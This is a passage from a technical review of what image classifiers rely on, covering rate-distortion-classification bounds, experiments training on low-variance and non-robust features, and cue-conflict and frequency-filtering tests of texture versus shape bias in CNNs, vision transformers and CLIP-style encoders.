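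A one-dimensional example from Liu and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of classifier. The two classes are Gaussian, with means −1 and +1, variance 1 and frequencies of 70% and 30%. Noise of variance 1 is added to each value, and the decoder multiplies the result by a constant a. The fixed classifier uses the threshold that is best for the original values. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* that squared error is lowest at a = 0.67, the fixed classifier's error at a = 0.50, and the distance between distributions at a = 0.81. The conflict between these three goals disappears as the noise shrinks to zero.

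The conflict is also small in this example. The fixed classifier misclassifies about 20.4% of values at its best setting and about 20.6% at the setting that minimizes squared error. The conflict disappears if the classifier can move its threshold, because multiplying by any nonzero a loses no information and the error stays at 20.4%.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer conflict when they trained networks to remove heavy noise from handwritten digits and to enlarge small images. They varied the weights on squared error, realism and a fixed classifier's error. Better classification came with higher distortion, less realism or both. As they increased the weight on classification, the digits looked less natural but seemed easier to recognise.

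A decoder can lose class information but cannot add any. Liu and colleagues prove that the best classifier for a decoder's output is never more accurate than the best classifier for its input, and Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, give a clearer proof. The two classifiers are equally accurate exactly when the processing never gives the same result for two inputs whose best labels differ. In the stripe example, the classifier's layers merge images with different starting positions but never images with different orientations, so the activations keep all the class information. The decoder then loses this information by turning both orientations into the same grey.

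Meeting this condition is much easier than reconstructing the images faithfully. If the horizontally striped images had a slightly lighter background, 0.51 instead of 0.50, the conditional means would be two different greys. A classifier trained on the decoded images could then be right every time, even though the stripes would still be missing. High accuracy after retraining would show that the decoded images contain some information about the class, but not necessarily the pattern the original classifier used.

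Processing can also help a classifier trained on limited data. Turgeman and Tirer analyse two Gaussian classes and a classifier that assigns each input to the class whose average training example is nearer. Their processing reduces the number of dimensions but keeps the full distance between the class means. They prove, up to an approximation that is accurate in high dimensions, that this lowers the error for any finite, balanced training set. With 1,000 dimensions, class means four standard deviations apart and ten training examples per class, their formula gives an error of about 30%, which falls to about 10% after a reduction to 100 dimensions. The best possible classifier has an error of 2.3% in both cases. A rise in accuracy after decoding therefore doesn't show that the decoder has recovered lost information.

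### Compression for a classifier

In restoration, the degraded data are fixed and only the decoder can change. In compression, the encoder sees the original image and chooses what to keep within a limited number of bits, called the rate. Recent work on compression usually measures lost class information by H(S | X̂), the uncertainty about the label S that remains when the output X̂ is known. This quantity does not depend on any particular classifier, so it is closest to the version of the tradeoff that uses the best classifier.

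Wang and colleagues derived the lowest possible rate for two simple sources, a single bit and a single Gaussian number, each correlated with a label. When they limit both distortion and label uncertainty, a code that meets the stricter limit automatically meets the other. Requiring realistic output as well as low label uncertainty does not increase the rate, but these two goals conflict when they fix the distortion at a level above zero.

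These results do not carry over to whole images. When there is only one number to encode, reproducing it more accurately always preserves more information about the label. But in the previous section's two-number example, a code can keep 99% of the variance and no information about the label, so a strict limit on distortion does not guarantee that the code preserves the class.

The same code can also serve different goals with different decoders. Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose (2025), in *A Theory of Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression*, prove that for a Gaussian number under squared error, one encoder is enough to reach every achievable combination of distortion and label uncertainty. On images of handwritten digits and house numbers, a shared encoder performed nearly as well as encoders designed for each goal. They also prove that, at a given rate, reaching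 the lowest label uncertainty requires at most twice the minimum squared error, the same factor of two (3 decibels) that Blau and Michaeli found for realism. The increase in error can be far smaller, as it is for the faint stripes.

Drawing a random compatible image can still classify less accurately than always choosing the more likely class. If the activations leave a 70% chance of one class and 30% of the other, a random draw belongs to the correct class 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while choosing the more likely class is right 70% of the time.

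Two studies work out further cases for single bits. Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose (2026), in *Rate-Distortion-Classification Representation Theory for Bernoulli Sources*, take a code that is already fixed, as a classifier's activations are, and compute which combinations of distortion and label uncertainty a decoder can reach. *Cross-Domain Lossy Compression via Constrained Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2026) starts from a noisy input and requires the output to follow a chosen distribution and keep label uncertainty below a limit.

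A classifier that someone has already trained need not suit the images at all. Liyanaarachchi, Akkoc and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression*, study compression for a fixed classifier of this kind. They assume that it works well on some known distribution of images, and they prove a bound on its error on the reconstructions:

error ≤ p\* + C·r + Σ Pᵢ · d_TV(output for class i, known images of class i)

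Here p\* is the error of the best classifier on the original images, and r is the fixed classifier's error on the images it handles well. Pᵢ is the share of images the best classifier assigns to class i, and C corrects for differences in class frequencies. The sum measures, class by class, how far the reconstructions are from the images the fixed classifier handles well. The decoder lowers the bound by making its outputs resemble those images, even if the originals look different.

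The test used photographs of house numbers and a classifier trained only on handwritten digits. Given the original photographs, the classifier was wrong 89.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The encoder used a second classifier, trained on house numbers, which was wrong 7.9% of the time and served as a substitute for the best classifier. With these figures, the bound would be about 8.7% if the reconstructions matched the handwritten digits of each class perfectly. The trained compressors reduced the error considerably when the outputs were close to handwritten digits and the limit on distortion was not too tight. Sending the encoder's guess at the digit, which takes only about 3.3 bits, reduced the error further.

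Matching the outputs to handwritten digits as a whole, without regard to class, was less reliable. When the limit on distortion was very loose, outputs that looked more like handwritten digits led to more errors, because the decoder produced convincing digits unrelated to the photograph. Even the successful reconstructions reveal little about how the classifier responds to house numbers, because it labels the reconstructions correctly only once the decoder has replaced the original appearance with one it recognises.

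## Experiments that train classifiers on low-variance or non-robust signals alone

The proofs allow images to contain a class signal that can be removed with little squared error. To test whether real images contain one, researchers remove nearly everything else from the images and train a classifier from scratch on what remains. If that classifier labels unseen images better than chance, the remainder contains information about the class. Some experiments keep only certain principal components of each image. Others adversarially perturb images and relabel them so that only non-robust features can predict the new labels.

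### Training on some of the principal components

Balestriero and LeCun trained a convolutional network to classify TinyImageNet photographs after projecting every training and test image onto a chosen subspace. The dataset has 200 classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5%. The network reached 45% when the images kept only the highest-variance directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which held 20%.

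The two shares add up to 110%, so the subspaces overlap in components that hold about 10% of the variance. The subspaces also differ greatly in size. Balestriero and LeCun define them by their share of the variance, but CIFAR-10 figures from Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, allow a rough comparison. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 principal components, of which the first 16 hold about 72% of the variance and the first 512 about 98%. A top subspace with 90% of the variance would therefore have fewer than 512 components, and a bottom subspace with 20% would have more than 2,560, at least five times as many. The imbalance on TinyImageNet is probably no smaller, because its photographs have more pixels and neighbouring pixels are more alike.

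The bottom subspace may therefore do better partly because it has more components. This hardly affects what a reconstruction can lose, since the squared error from dropping a subspace depends on its variance and not on its number of components. But it does matter for Balestriero and LeCun's broader claim that the features most useful for reconstruction are the least informative for recognition. They found the same ordering at every share of variance they tried, except on datasets without backgrounds. They concluded that the top subspace cannot solve the task, although its 45% accuracy is ninety times that of guessing.

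People can recognise objects in the bottom subspace too. Balestriero and LeCun split images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a part with the top 75% of the variance and a part with the bottom 25%. They judged the objects easier to recognise in the bottom part, because the top part contains mostly coarse patterns.

Prach and Lampert separated the components more cleanly in experiments on CIFAR-10. They computed the components from the training images, projected all images onto a chosen subset of the components, turned the results back into images and trained a convolutional network on them. Random guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy.

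| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% |
| All | 100% | 94% |

A reconstruction that drops everything after component 512 loses only 2% of the variance, but a classifier trained on the lost part alone reaches 85% accuracy. One trained on the kept part reaches 91%, so retraining on these reconstructions would lower accuracy by only three percentage points. Much of the information about the class must therefore be present in both parts, although they share no components.

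High-variance components are more informative per component than low-variance ones. The first 512 components give 91% accuracy, while the last 1,024 give 39%. With only the first 16, however, the network labelled 99% of its training images correctly but only 43% of the test images, so most of what it learned did not carry over to new photographs.

The low-variance signals are very faint. Typical deviations from the average image scale with the square root of the variance, so they shrink to about 14% of their original size when 2% of the variance remains, and to about 1.4% when 0.02% remains. If pixel values in the original photographs typically lie 60 units from their average, the remaining deviations are about 8 units and less than 1 unit, respectively.

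Prach and Lampert also trained networks whose class scores can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change to the input. If the winning class leads by enough, the network's answer is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation up to a given length. They set this length to 36 units of 8-bit pixel value, or only 0.65 units per value when spread evenly over the image. Robust accuracy, the share of test images labeled correctly with this guarantee, was 62% with all the components and 61% with the first 512, so the remaining components added almost nothing.

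On the mixed dataset in the table, which leaves out components 17 to 512, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy. Robust accuracy was only 35%, little more than the 31% from the first 16 components alone. The signals that robust classifiers need are therefore mostly in these middle components, and ordinary classifiers can do without them.

This dataset resembles an artificial problem that Prach and Lampert analyze. Each input consists of several large numbers, each +1 or −1, and one tiny number whose sign gives the label. The large numbers also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule, and the number of examples needed to learn that rule grows exponentially with the number of large numbers. A classifier that uses the tiny number is always right on ordinary inputs, but Prach and Lampert prove that, for any given number of examples, adding enough large numbers makes any learning method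 average less than 51% robust accuracy. A classifier may therefore rely on a low-variance signal because it is easy to learn, even when the high-variance part determines the class completely.

Selecting by spatial frequency instead of variance gives a similar result. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained classifiers on only the high-frequency part of images, which they learned to classify correctly. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) cites this as another case of a network learning from data that look meaningless to people.

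### Perturbing and relabelling the images

Principal components are fixed directions, chosen without regard to any classifier. Ilyas and colleagues instead let a trained classifier pick out the signal. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and change the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to that class.
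3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the changed images and their new labels.
5. Test the new classifier on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A picture of a dog may have the label "cat", and only a perturbation too small to notice suggests a cat.

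In one version, the target class is random, so the visible content has no relation to the new label. In the other, a fixed permutation of the classes determines the target, so every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "frog". The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, and a network that learned only from it would call the dogs in the test set cats. Its accuracy would be close to zero, well below chance.

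Springer and colleagues repeated both versions. The table gives both studies' accuracy on ordinary test images. The ImageNet subset has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Springer and colleagues | ImageNet subset, Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet subset, Springer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
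| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 46.8% | 87.9% | 49.2% |
| Perturbed, permuted labels | 43.7% | 21.9% | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

All the accuracies are above chance, but they depend heavily on the set-up. On CIFAR-10 with permuted labels, Springer and colleagues obtained half the accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues did. On the ImageNet subset, they used smaller images and a smaller network, which may explain part of the gap there.

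The two-number example from the linear proofs shows why the method works. Adding 0.2 to the second number of a class −1 image makes that number positive, and the image receives the label +1. The new classifier learns that a positive second number means +1, which is also correct for ordinary images.

Suppose the original classifier also had a flaw, such as a large weight on a third number that varies little and is unrelated to the class. If an attack exploited this number, the new classifier would learn to rely on it and would do no better than chance on ordinary images. High accuracy on ordinary images therefore indicates that the attack changed something that predicts the class.

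Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial perturbations that don't rely on useful features. They fool one classifier but not others, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept this result and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The result also serves as a control for the original experiment, because it shows that perturbing and relabelling images isn't enough to produce accuracy on ordinary images.

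Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network architectures on images they had perturbed with a single ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is consistent with different networks learning similar non-robust features from the same photographs.

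"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trains networks on images made by matching activations. Each image started as a randomly chosen photograph, whose pixels were adjusted until the activations just before a classifier's final layer were close to those of a second photograph. The adjusted image was then given the second photograph's label. With an ordinary classifier, it tended to look like the first photograph, but networks trained on such images still reached good accuracy on unmodified photographs. A decoder that received these activations would produce almost the same output for the adjusted image as for the second photograph, although the two look different, so it would show the wrong scene for at least one of them.

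### A replication on medical images

Photographs of animals and vehicles might be unusual in this respect. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the version with random target classes on five medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT and ultrasound. They limited the attack to changing each pixel value by at most 4 units out of 255, and used only training images that the first classifier had labelled correctly. Because some classes have many more images than others, they report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

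The retrained classifiers did much better than chance on all five datasets. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing. It was 81.62% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, compared with 50% for guessing. Doubling the limit on the perturbation raised some results and lowered others, but all stayed well above chance.

The limit of 4 units keeps the perturbation's MSE at or below 16, so the PSNR between the perturbed and unperturbed images is at least 36 decibels. If a decoder received the activations of one of these training images and returned the unperturbed original, it would score at least 36 decibels and a viewer would see nothing wrong, but it would have removed the only pattern added to link the image to its new label. Non-robust features in ordinary images are part of the photograph rather than the product of an attack,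 so they may be stronger or weaker than this perturbation.

Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained on adversarially perturbed images. This adversarial training discourages a network from relying on non-robust features. They tested both kinds of classifier on clean images and on images altered by contrast changes, noise, blur, JPEG compression and other changes, averaging the results over the altered versions.

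| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five datasets, but it raised accuracy on altered images for every dataset except the chest X-rays. The classifiers retrained only on relabelled images generally lost much of their accuracy on altered images, as the ordinary classifiers did, and most ended only slightly above chance. They too did well on the altered X-rays.

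Mouton and colleagues attribute the losses to non-robust features. The comparison supports this, but adversarial training changes more than a classifier's use of those features. Also, none of the classifiers had been trained on these alterations, and the paper acknowledges that such training might have reduced the gap. Blur and JPEG compression resemble the errors of a decoder because they remove fine detail and keep the coarse picture. But the results are averages, so they don't show how much of the loss came from these two.

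The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the classifiers were convolutional networks of the same type. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results for larger images and for transformers, the other main type of image network, but have not tested this.

### Leakage from robust features

A small perturbation can also change a robust feature slightly, and that may be enough for a classifier to learn from. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images under each label are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 for both labels before the attack. The attack raises the average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for those labelled "dog".

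A simple classifier trained on these images would give the feature a small positive weight. It would fit the training set poorly, because half the images labelled "cat" still have negative values. But on ordinary images, where cats are at 1 and dogs at −1, any positive weight would label every image correctly. A tiny correlation in training could therefore produce high test accuracy without any non-robust feature.

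Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 using ten robust linear features. A linear classifier trained on the randomly labelled images with only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing. More complex robust features might leak more. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, which is close to the ImageNet result of Ilyas and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests.

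Leakage can't raise accuracy when the labels are permuted. In the example, every cat would have the label "dog" and a value of 0.9 after the attack, and every dog would have the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. The classifier would learn a negative weight and misclassify every ordinary image. Goh's linear classifier reached 6.81% with permuted labels, which is below chance, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in this setting. The lower set of figures, from 21.9% to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.3% to 64.4% on the ImageNet subset, is therefore the stronger evidence.

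The same concern applies to the medical experiments, which used random targets. Leakage may account for some of the 59.24% on PathMNIST. The X-rays have only two classes, so if the target always differed from the true class, the procedure swapped the two labels. Leakage would then lower the classifier's accuracy, and the 81.62% would be strong evidence for non-robust features.

### Copying the first classifier

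Eric Wallace raised another objection in a published comment, suggesting that the new classifier merely copies the one that supplied the perturbations. Wallace showed that a network can learn to classify correctly from unperturbed, wrongly labelled images if the labels are a trained model's mistakes. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a moderately accurate model that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It labels a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on such mistakes also learns to associate green with frogs. That association helps the new network classify ordinary images, where frogs often appear on green.

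Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network can't be copying the first classifier's weights, because the experiment also works across architectures. It may copy the first classifier's features, which is what they set out to show. If those non-robust features did not predict the class, a network that copied them would do badly on ordinary images.

This answers whether such features predict the class, but copying affects what the accuracies measure. The accuracies depend on which features the first classifier has learned, how strongly an attack can change them, and how well a second network can learn them from the altered images. They don't estimate all the class information in non-robust features, which may be one reason the results of Ilyas and colleagues differ so much from those of Springer and colleagues.

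### Usefulness outside supervised training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that predicting labels is too narrow a test of whether a feature is real, because a real feature should also help networks that learn from images without labels. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images so that a network associates it with a class.

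To test this, they used the activation-matching method to build one set of images with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set using ordinary training with labels, contrastive learning (a form of joint embedding), masked image modelling (which fills in hidden patches), and a diffusion model. They trained a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with ordinary images.

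| Images used for training | CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | TinyImageNet, worst of the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly robust features | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Mostly non-robust features | 0.307 | 0.134 |

On TinyImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 when the network learned from labels, so the features lost most of their value only when it learned without them. Similarly, adversarial examples made for one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks with other architectures but transferred poorly to networks trained by the other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

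The theory of linear reconstruction predicts part of this result. Masked image modelling and diffusion models both learn to restore pixels, and this training only weakly favours keeping patterns that contribute little to squared error. Most of what is visible in these images comes from a photograph unrelated to the label, so a network that reconstructs them well could easily miss the label signal. Poor results with these two methods therefore don't rule out a signal that supervised classifiers can use.

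Contrastive learning needs a different explanation because it does not reconstruct images. On CIFAR-10, its ratio was 0.433 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Its alterations to the images may destroy faint patterns or train the network to ignore them, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

The comparison with a backdoor is also imperfect because a planted mark is absent from ordinary images. A network that had learned only the mark would fail on those images. The networks in the relabelling experiments succeed on them, so ordinary images must contain the patterns these networks learned. Whether to call such patterns real features depends on the purpose. There is reason to exclude them from a representation meant for many tasks, but not from an explanation of a supervised classifier's decision.

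### Entanglement with visible patterns

Springer and colleagues accept that non-robust features are useful. They suggest that these features respond to small parts of visible patterns rather than to quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with the object.

To tell the two apart, they took classifiers trained on perturbed and relabelled images, which should have learned only non-robust features, and tested them on images that should contain only robust features. They made the test images by matching the activations of adversarially trained networks. If the two kinds of features responded to unrelated patterns, classifiers trained with random labels should do no better than chance, and those trained with permuted labels should do worse than chance.

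The classifiers trained with random labels scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on the ImageNet subset. Those trained with permuted labels, which rule out leakage, scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on the ImageNet subset. Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet subset. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the ImageNet subset and weak for CIFAR-10, although even a score slightly above chance is some evidence when the visible content suggests the wrong class.

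The test depends on how well activation matching separates the two kinds of features, and the separation is probably incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way on these "robust" images resist attacks reasonably well. Li and colleagues repeated this with a stronger attack, which reduced accuracy to 12.37% in one test. An ordinary network can evidently still learn fragile features from these images. This could happen because small parts of visible patterns predict the class by themselves, or because the method left unrelated non-robust patterns in the images.

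If Springer and colleagues are right, a person who knew where to look might notice that such a pattern was missing from a decoded image.

### Signals a classifier can learn and signals it uses

The retraining experiments show that ordinary images contain low-variance and non-robust signals and that a network can learn to classify from them, but not that an ordinary classifier does so. The network that Prach and Lampert trained on components 513 to 3,072 had nothing else to learn from, and training could adjust all its weights to very faint inputs. A classifier trained on complete images also has the first 512 components, which are enough for 91% accuracy. It reaches 94%, but it could rely heavily on the low-variance components or hardly at all.

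The experiment with permuted labels comes closer to testing which features a network uses, because both the visible content and the perturbation predict the new labels. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the trained networks relied on the perturbation's non-robust features more often than on the visible content when they labelled ordinary images. But the attack had strengthened those features until the first classifier strongly favoured the target class. The same features may be weaker in ordinary photographs, and a network trained on ordinary photographs might rely more on the visible content.

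The perturbations change the answer of the classifier used to produce them, so that classifier must respond to these patterns when an attack makes them strong enough. Its correct answers on ordinary images could still depend mainly on other patterns.

A result for one classifier may not hold for another. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier, with 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, on images built to match the activations of a second network. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the second network was also ordinary and 79.9% when the second network had gone through mild adversarial training. They infer that ordinary networks share their robust features more than their non-robust ones. To find out which patterns a particular classifier uses, researchers have to keep its weights fixed and remove or alter the patterns in its input images.

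## Tests on trained classifiers: texture, fine detail and low-variance directions

Researchers can test a trained classifier without changing its weights by making two cues in an image conflict, removing one of them, masking it with noise, or searching for the smallest image change that alters the predicted label. These methods measure different things, and researchers using them have reached different conclusions about the same networks.

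### Texture against shape

The best-known test dates from 2019. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a style-transfer network to give the outline of one object the surface of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the test contains 1,280 such images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 photographs that supply the shapes and 48 that supply the textures. A network's score is

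shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where the two counts are the images it labels by shape and by texture. Images that it assigns to neither class don't count. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the texture in 77% of the counted cases, whereas people nearly always chose the shape. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

The test images favour texture for reasons that have little to do with the network. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, and includes colours and pieces of outline. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as special training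 on stylised images had. People answered by clicking on silhouettes of the 16 objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

The score also doesn't show how rarely networks recognise either cue. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%, so they named neither on about three quarters. A network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%.

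Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images meant to show a clean shape or a clean texture, using ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as brain coral. They scored each network by how high the correct label ranked among all its labels. On these images, the ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral. They chose the classes and images so that both cues were easy to recognise, which pushes the result towards balance. The gap between 0.77 and 0.49 mostly shows how much the measured preference depends on the images.

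### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues degraded one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, using 800 photographs from the same 16 classes. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape (parts and contours) by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the degraded photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

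| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a ViT trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 6 by 6 grid leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide, with their texture intact. The ResNet-50 with basic training still lost almost three quarters of its accuracy, whereas a network that recognised objects by texture alone should lose little. Burgert and colleagues conclude that this ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

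The figure for texture probably overstates how well the networks do without it. By the paper's own measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the local variation and half of the high-frequency energy, so the networks still had some texture to use. Most of the photographs were also among those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they probably contain several strong cues. Shuffling has the opposite problem, because it creates straight seams that ordinary photographs don't have, and these may cause some of the loss. Modern training may help partly because it includes alterations that resemble the seams.

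The results also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images, and repeated the removals. Shape mattered most for photographs. In medical imaging, removing colour was the most consistently harmful, though smoothing the texture also hurt performance on tissue slides and blood cells. In remote sensing, smoothing caused large losses on all five datasets, probably because fields and residential areas are recognisable by their surface patterns. A decoder that smooths surfaces would therefore do more harm to a land-cover classifier than to one that labels pets.

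The two designs can disagree about the same network. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for each class and picks the class with the highest total. In a photograph of a cat, the outline adds 3 points for "cat", the fur adds 4, and no other class gets more than 2. "Cat" still wins by 3 to 2 without the fur and by 4 to 2 without the outline, so removing either cue leaves the accuracy unchanged. But replacing the fur with elephant skin, which adds 4 points for "elephant", makes "elephant" win by 4 to 3. The same would happen on every such image, so the classifier would score as completely texture-biased.

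Both results are correct, because the conflict test compares the strength of two cues, while the removal test measures whether the remaining cues are enough to classify the image. Accuracy after removal can also hide how much a cue contributes. Removing the fur cuts the lead of "cat" from 5 points to 1, but the label stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

### Spatial frequency

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for patterns that people can't see at all. They split each CIFAR-10 image into a low-frequency copy and a high-frequency copy and gave both to a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images. They show eight test images whose low-frequency copy looks almost identical to the original, but the network mislabels it. The network correctly labels the high-frequency copy, in which a person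 can make out very little.

These images show that such cases exist, but not how common they are, because Wang and colleagues selected them. A test of an object detector on 5,000 photographs gives a better idea of the average. The detector's mean average precision, a standard score for finding and naming objects, was 35.6% for the originals, 27.5% for the low-frequency copies and 10.7% for the high-frequency copies. It therefore kept about 77% of its score without the fine detail. Some of the loss involved small objects that also looked blurred to people after filtering. In 1,684 of the photographs, the detector recognised some objects better in the low-frequency copy.

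Filtered images differ from anything the network saw in training, so an error may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing pattern. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, avoided this problem by adding two cues to the training images. In one class of face photographs, they darkened every second row of pixels by 10% and added a 15-by-15-pixel white square at a random position. Either cue was enough to identify the class. A small vision transformer learned the task perfectly, and its attention maps covered the striped area and almost entirely missed the square. When the researchers smoothed the images before training, the maps shifted to the square and accuracy was still 99.8%.

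Removing each cue from the trained network's input would have given stronger evidence than attention maps. The stripes also covered nearly the whole picture, while the square was small and moved around. Still, the example shows that a network can rely more on a faint cue than on an obvious one that would also work. Leaving out either cue would add a similar amount to a decoder's error. On a face with pixel values around 120, flattening the stripes adds about 36 to the MSE, and erasing the square adds only about 82 because the square, though bright, covers just 0.4% of the image.

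Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise instead of removing detail. They had 14 people and 76 trained networks sort greyscale, low-contrast photographs into 16 classes, with noise confined to one octave of spatial frequency at a time. For each octave, they measured how much noise brought accuracy down to 50%. People were vulnerable in a band only one octave wide, around 28 to 56 cycles per image (waves 4 to 8 pixels long). The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise too fine or too coarse to trouble people still disrupted the networks.

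A network may be sensitive to noise in a frequency band without using the information ordinary photographs contain there, because the noise can activate its features. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise and filtering out frequencies give different results even for people. They found that adversarial training widened the band in which noise disrupted a ResNet-50, although this training discourages the use of non-robust features.

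### Large pretrained encoders

Recent tests use large vision transformers trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open version of CLIP, without changing the network. They measured shape bias on the original cue-conflict images and accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or stylised images.

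| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a much larger transformer | 0.87 | 80% |

Most of OpenCLIP's texture choices therefore depended on fine detail, and without that detail it could usually use shape instead. The small fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the task has only 16 broad classes and many of the images contain added noise or other distortions, some of which blurring might reduce. Accuracy might fall much more if the task were to tell apart similar dog breeds in clean photographs.

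The blur also shows that filtering and noise can give different answers. Subramanian and colleagues found that people are most vulnerable to noise in the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image. The blur leaves only about 15% of a wave's amplitude at 28 cycles and less than 0.1% at 56, yet OpenCLIP did almost as well with hardly any of this band.

Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP networks and three versions of DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabelled images. On their new images, all six preferred shape. On the original cue-conflict images, two of the three OpenCLIP networks had shown no clear preference.

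Encoders may still hold fine detail that a particular classifier doesn't use. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed all frequencies below 32 cycles per image and trained linear probes on the activations of frozen encoders, using 16 images per class. The table gives averages over 11 datasets.

| Encoder | Accuracy from high frequencies only | Share of accuracy on full images |
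|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
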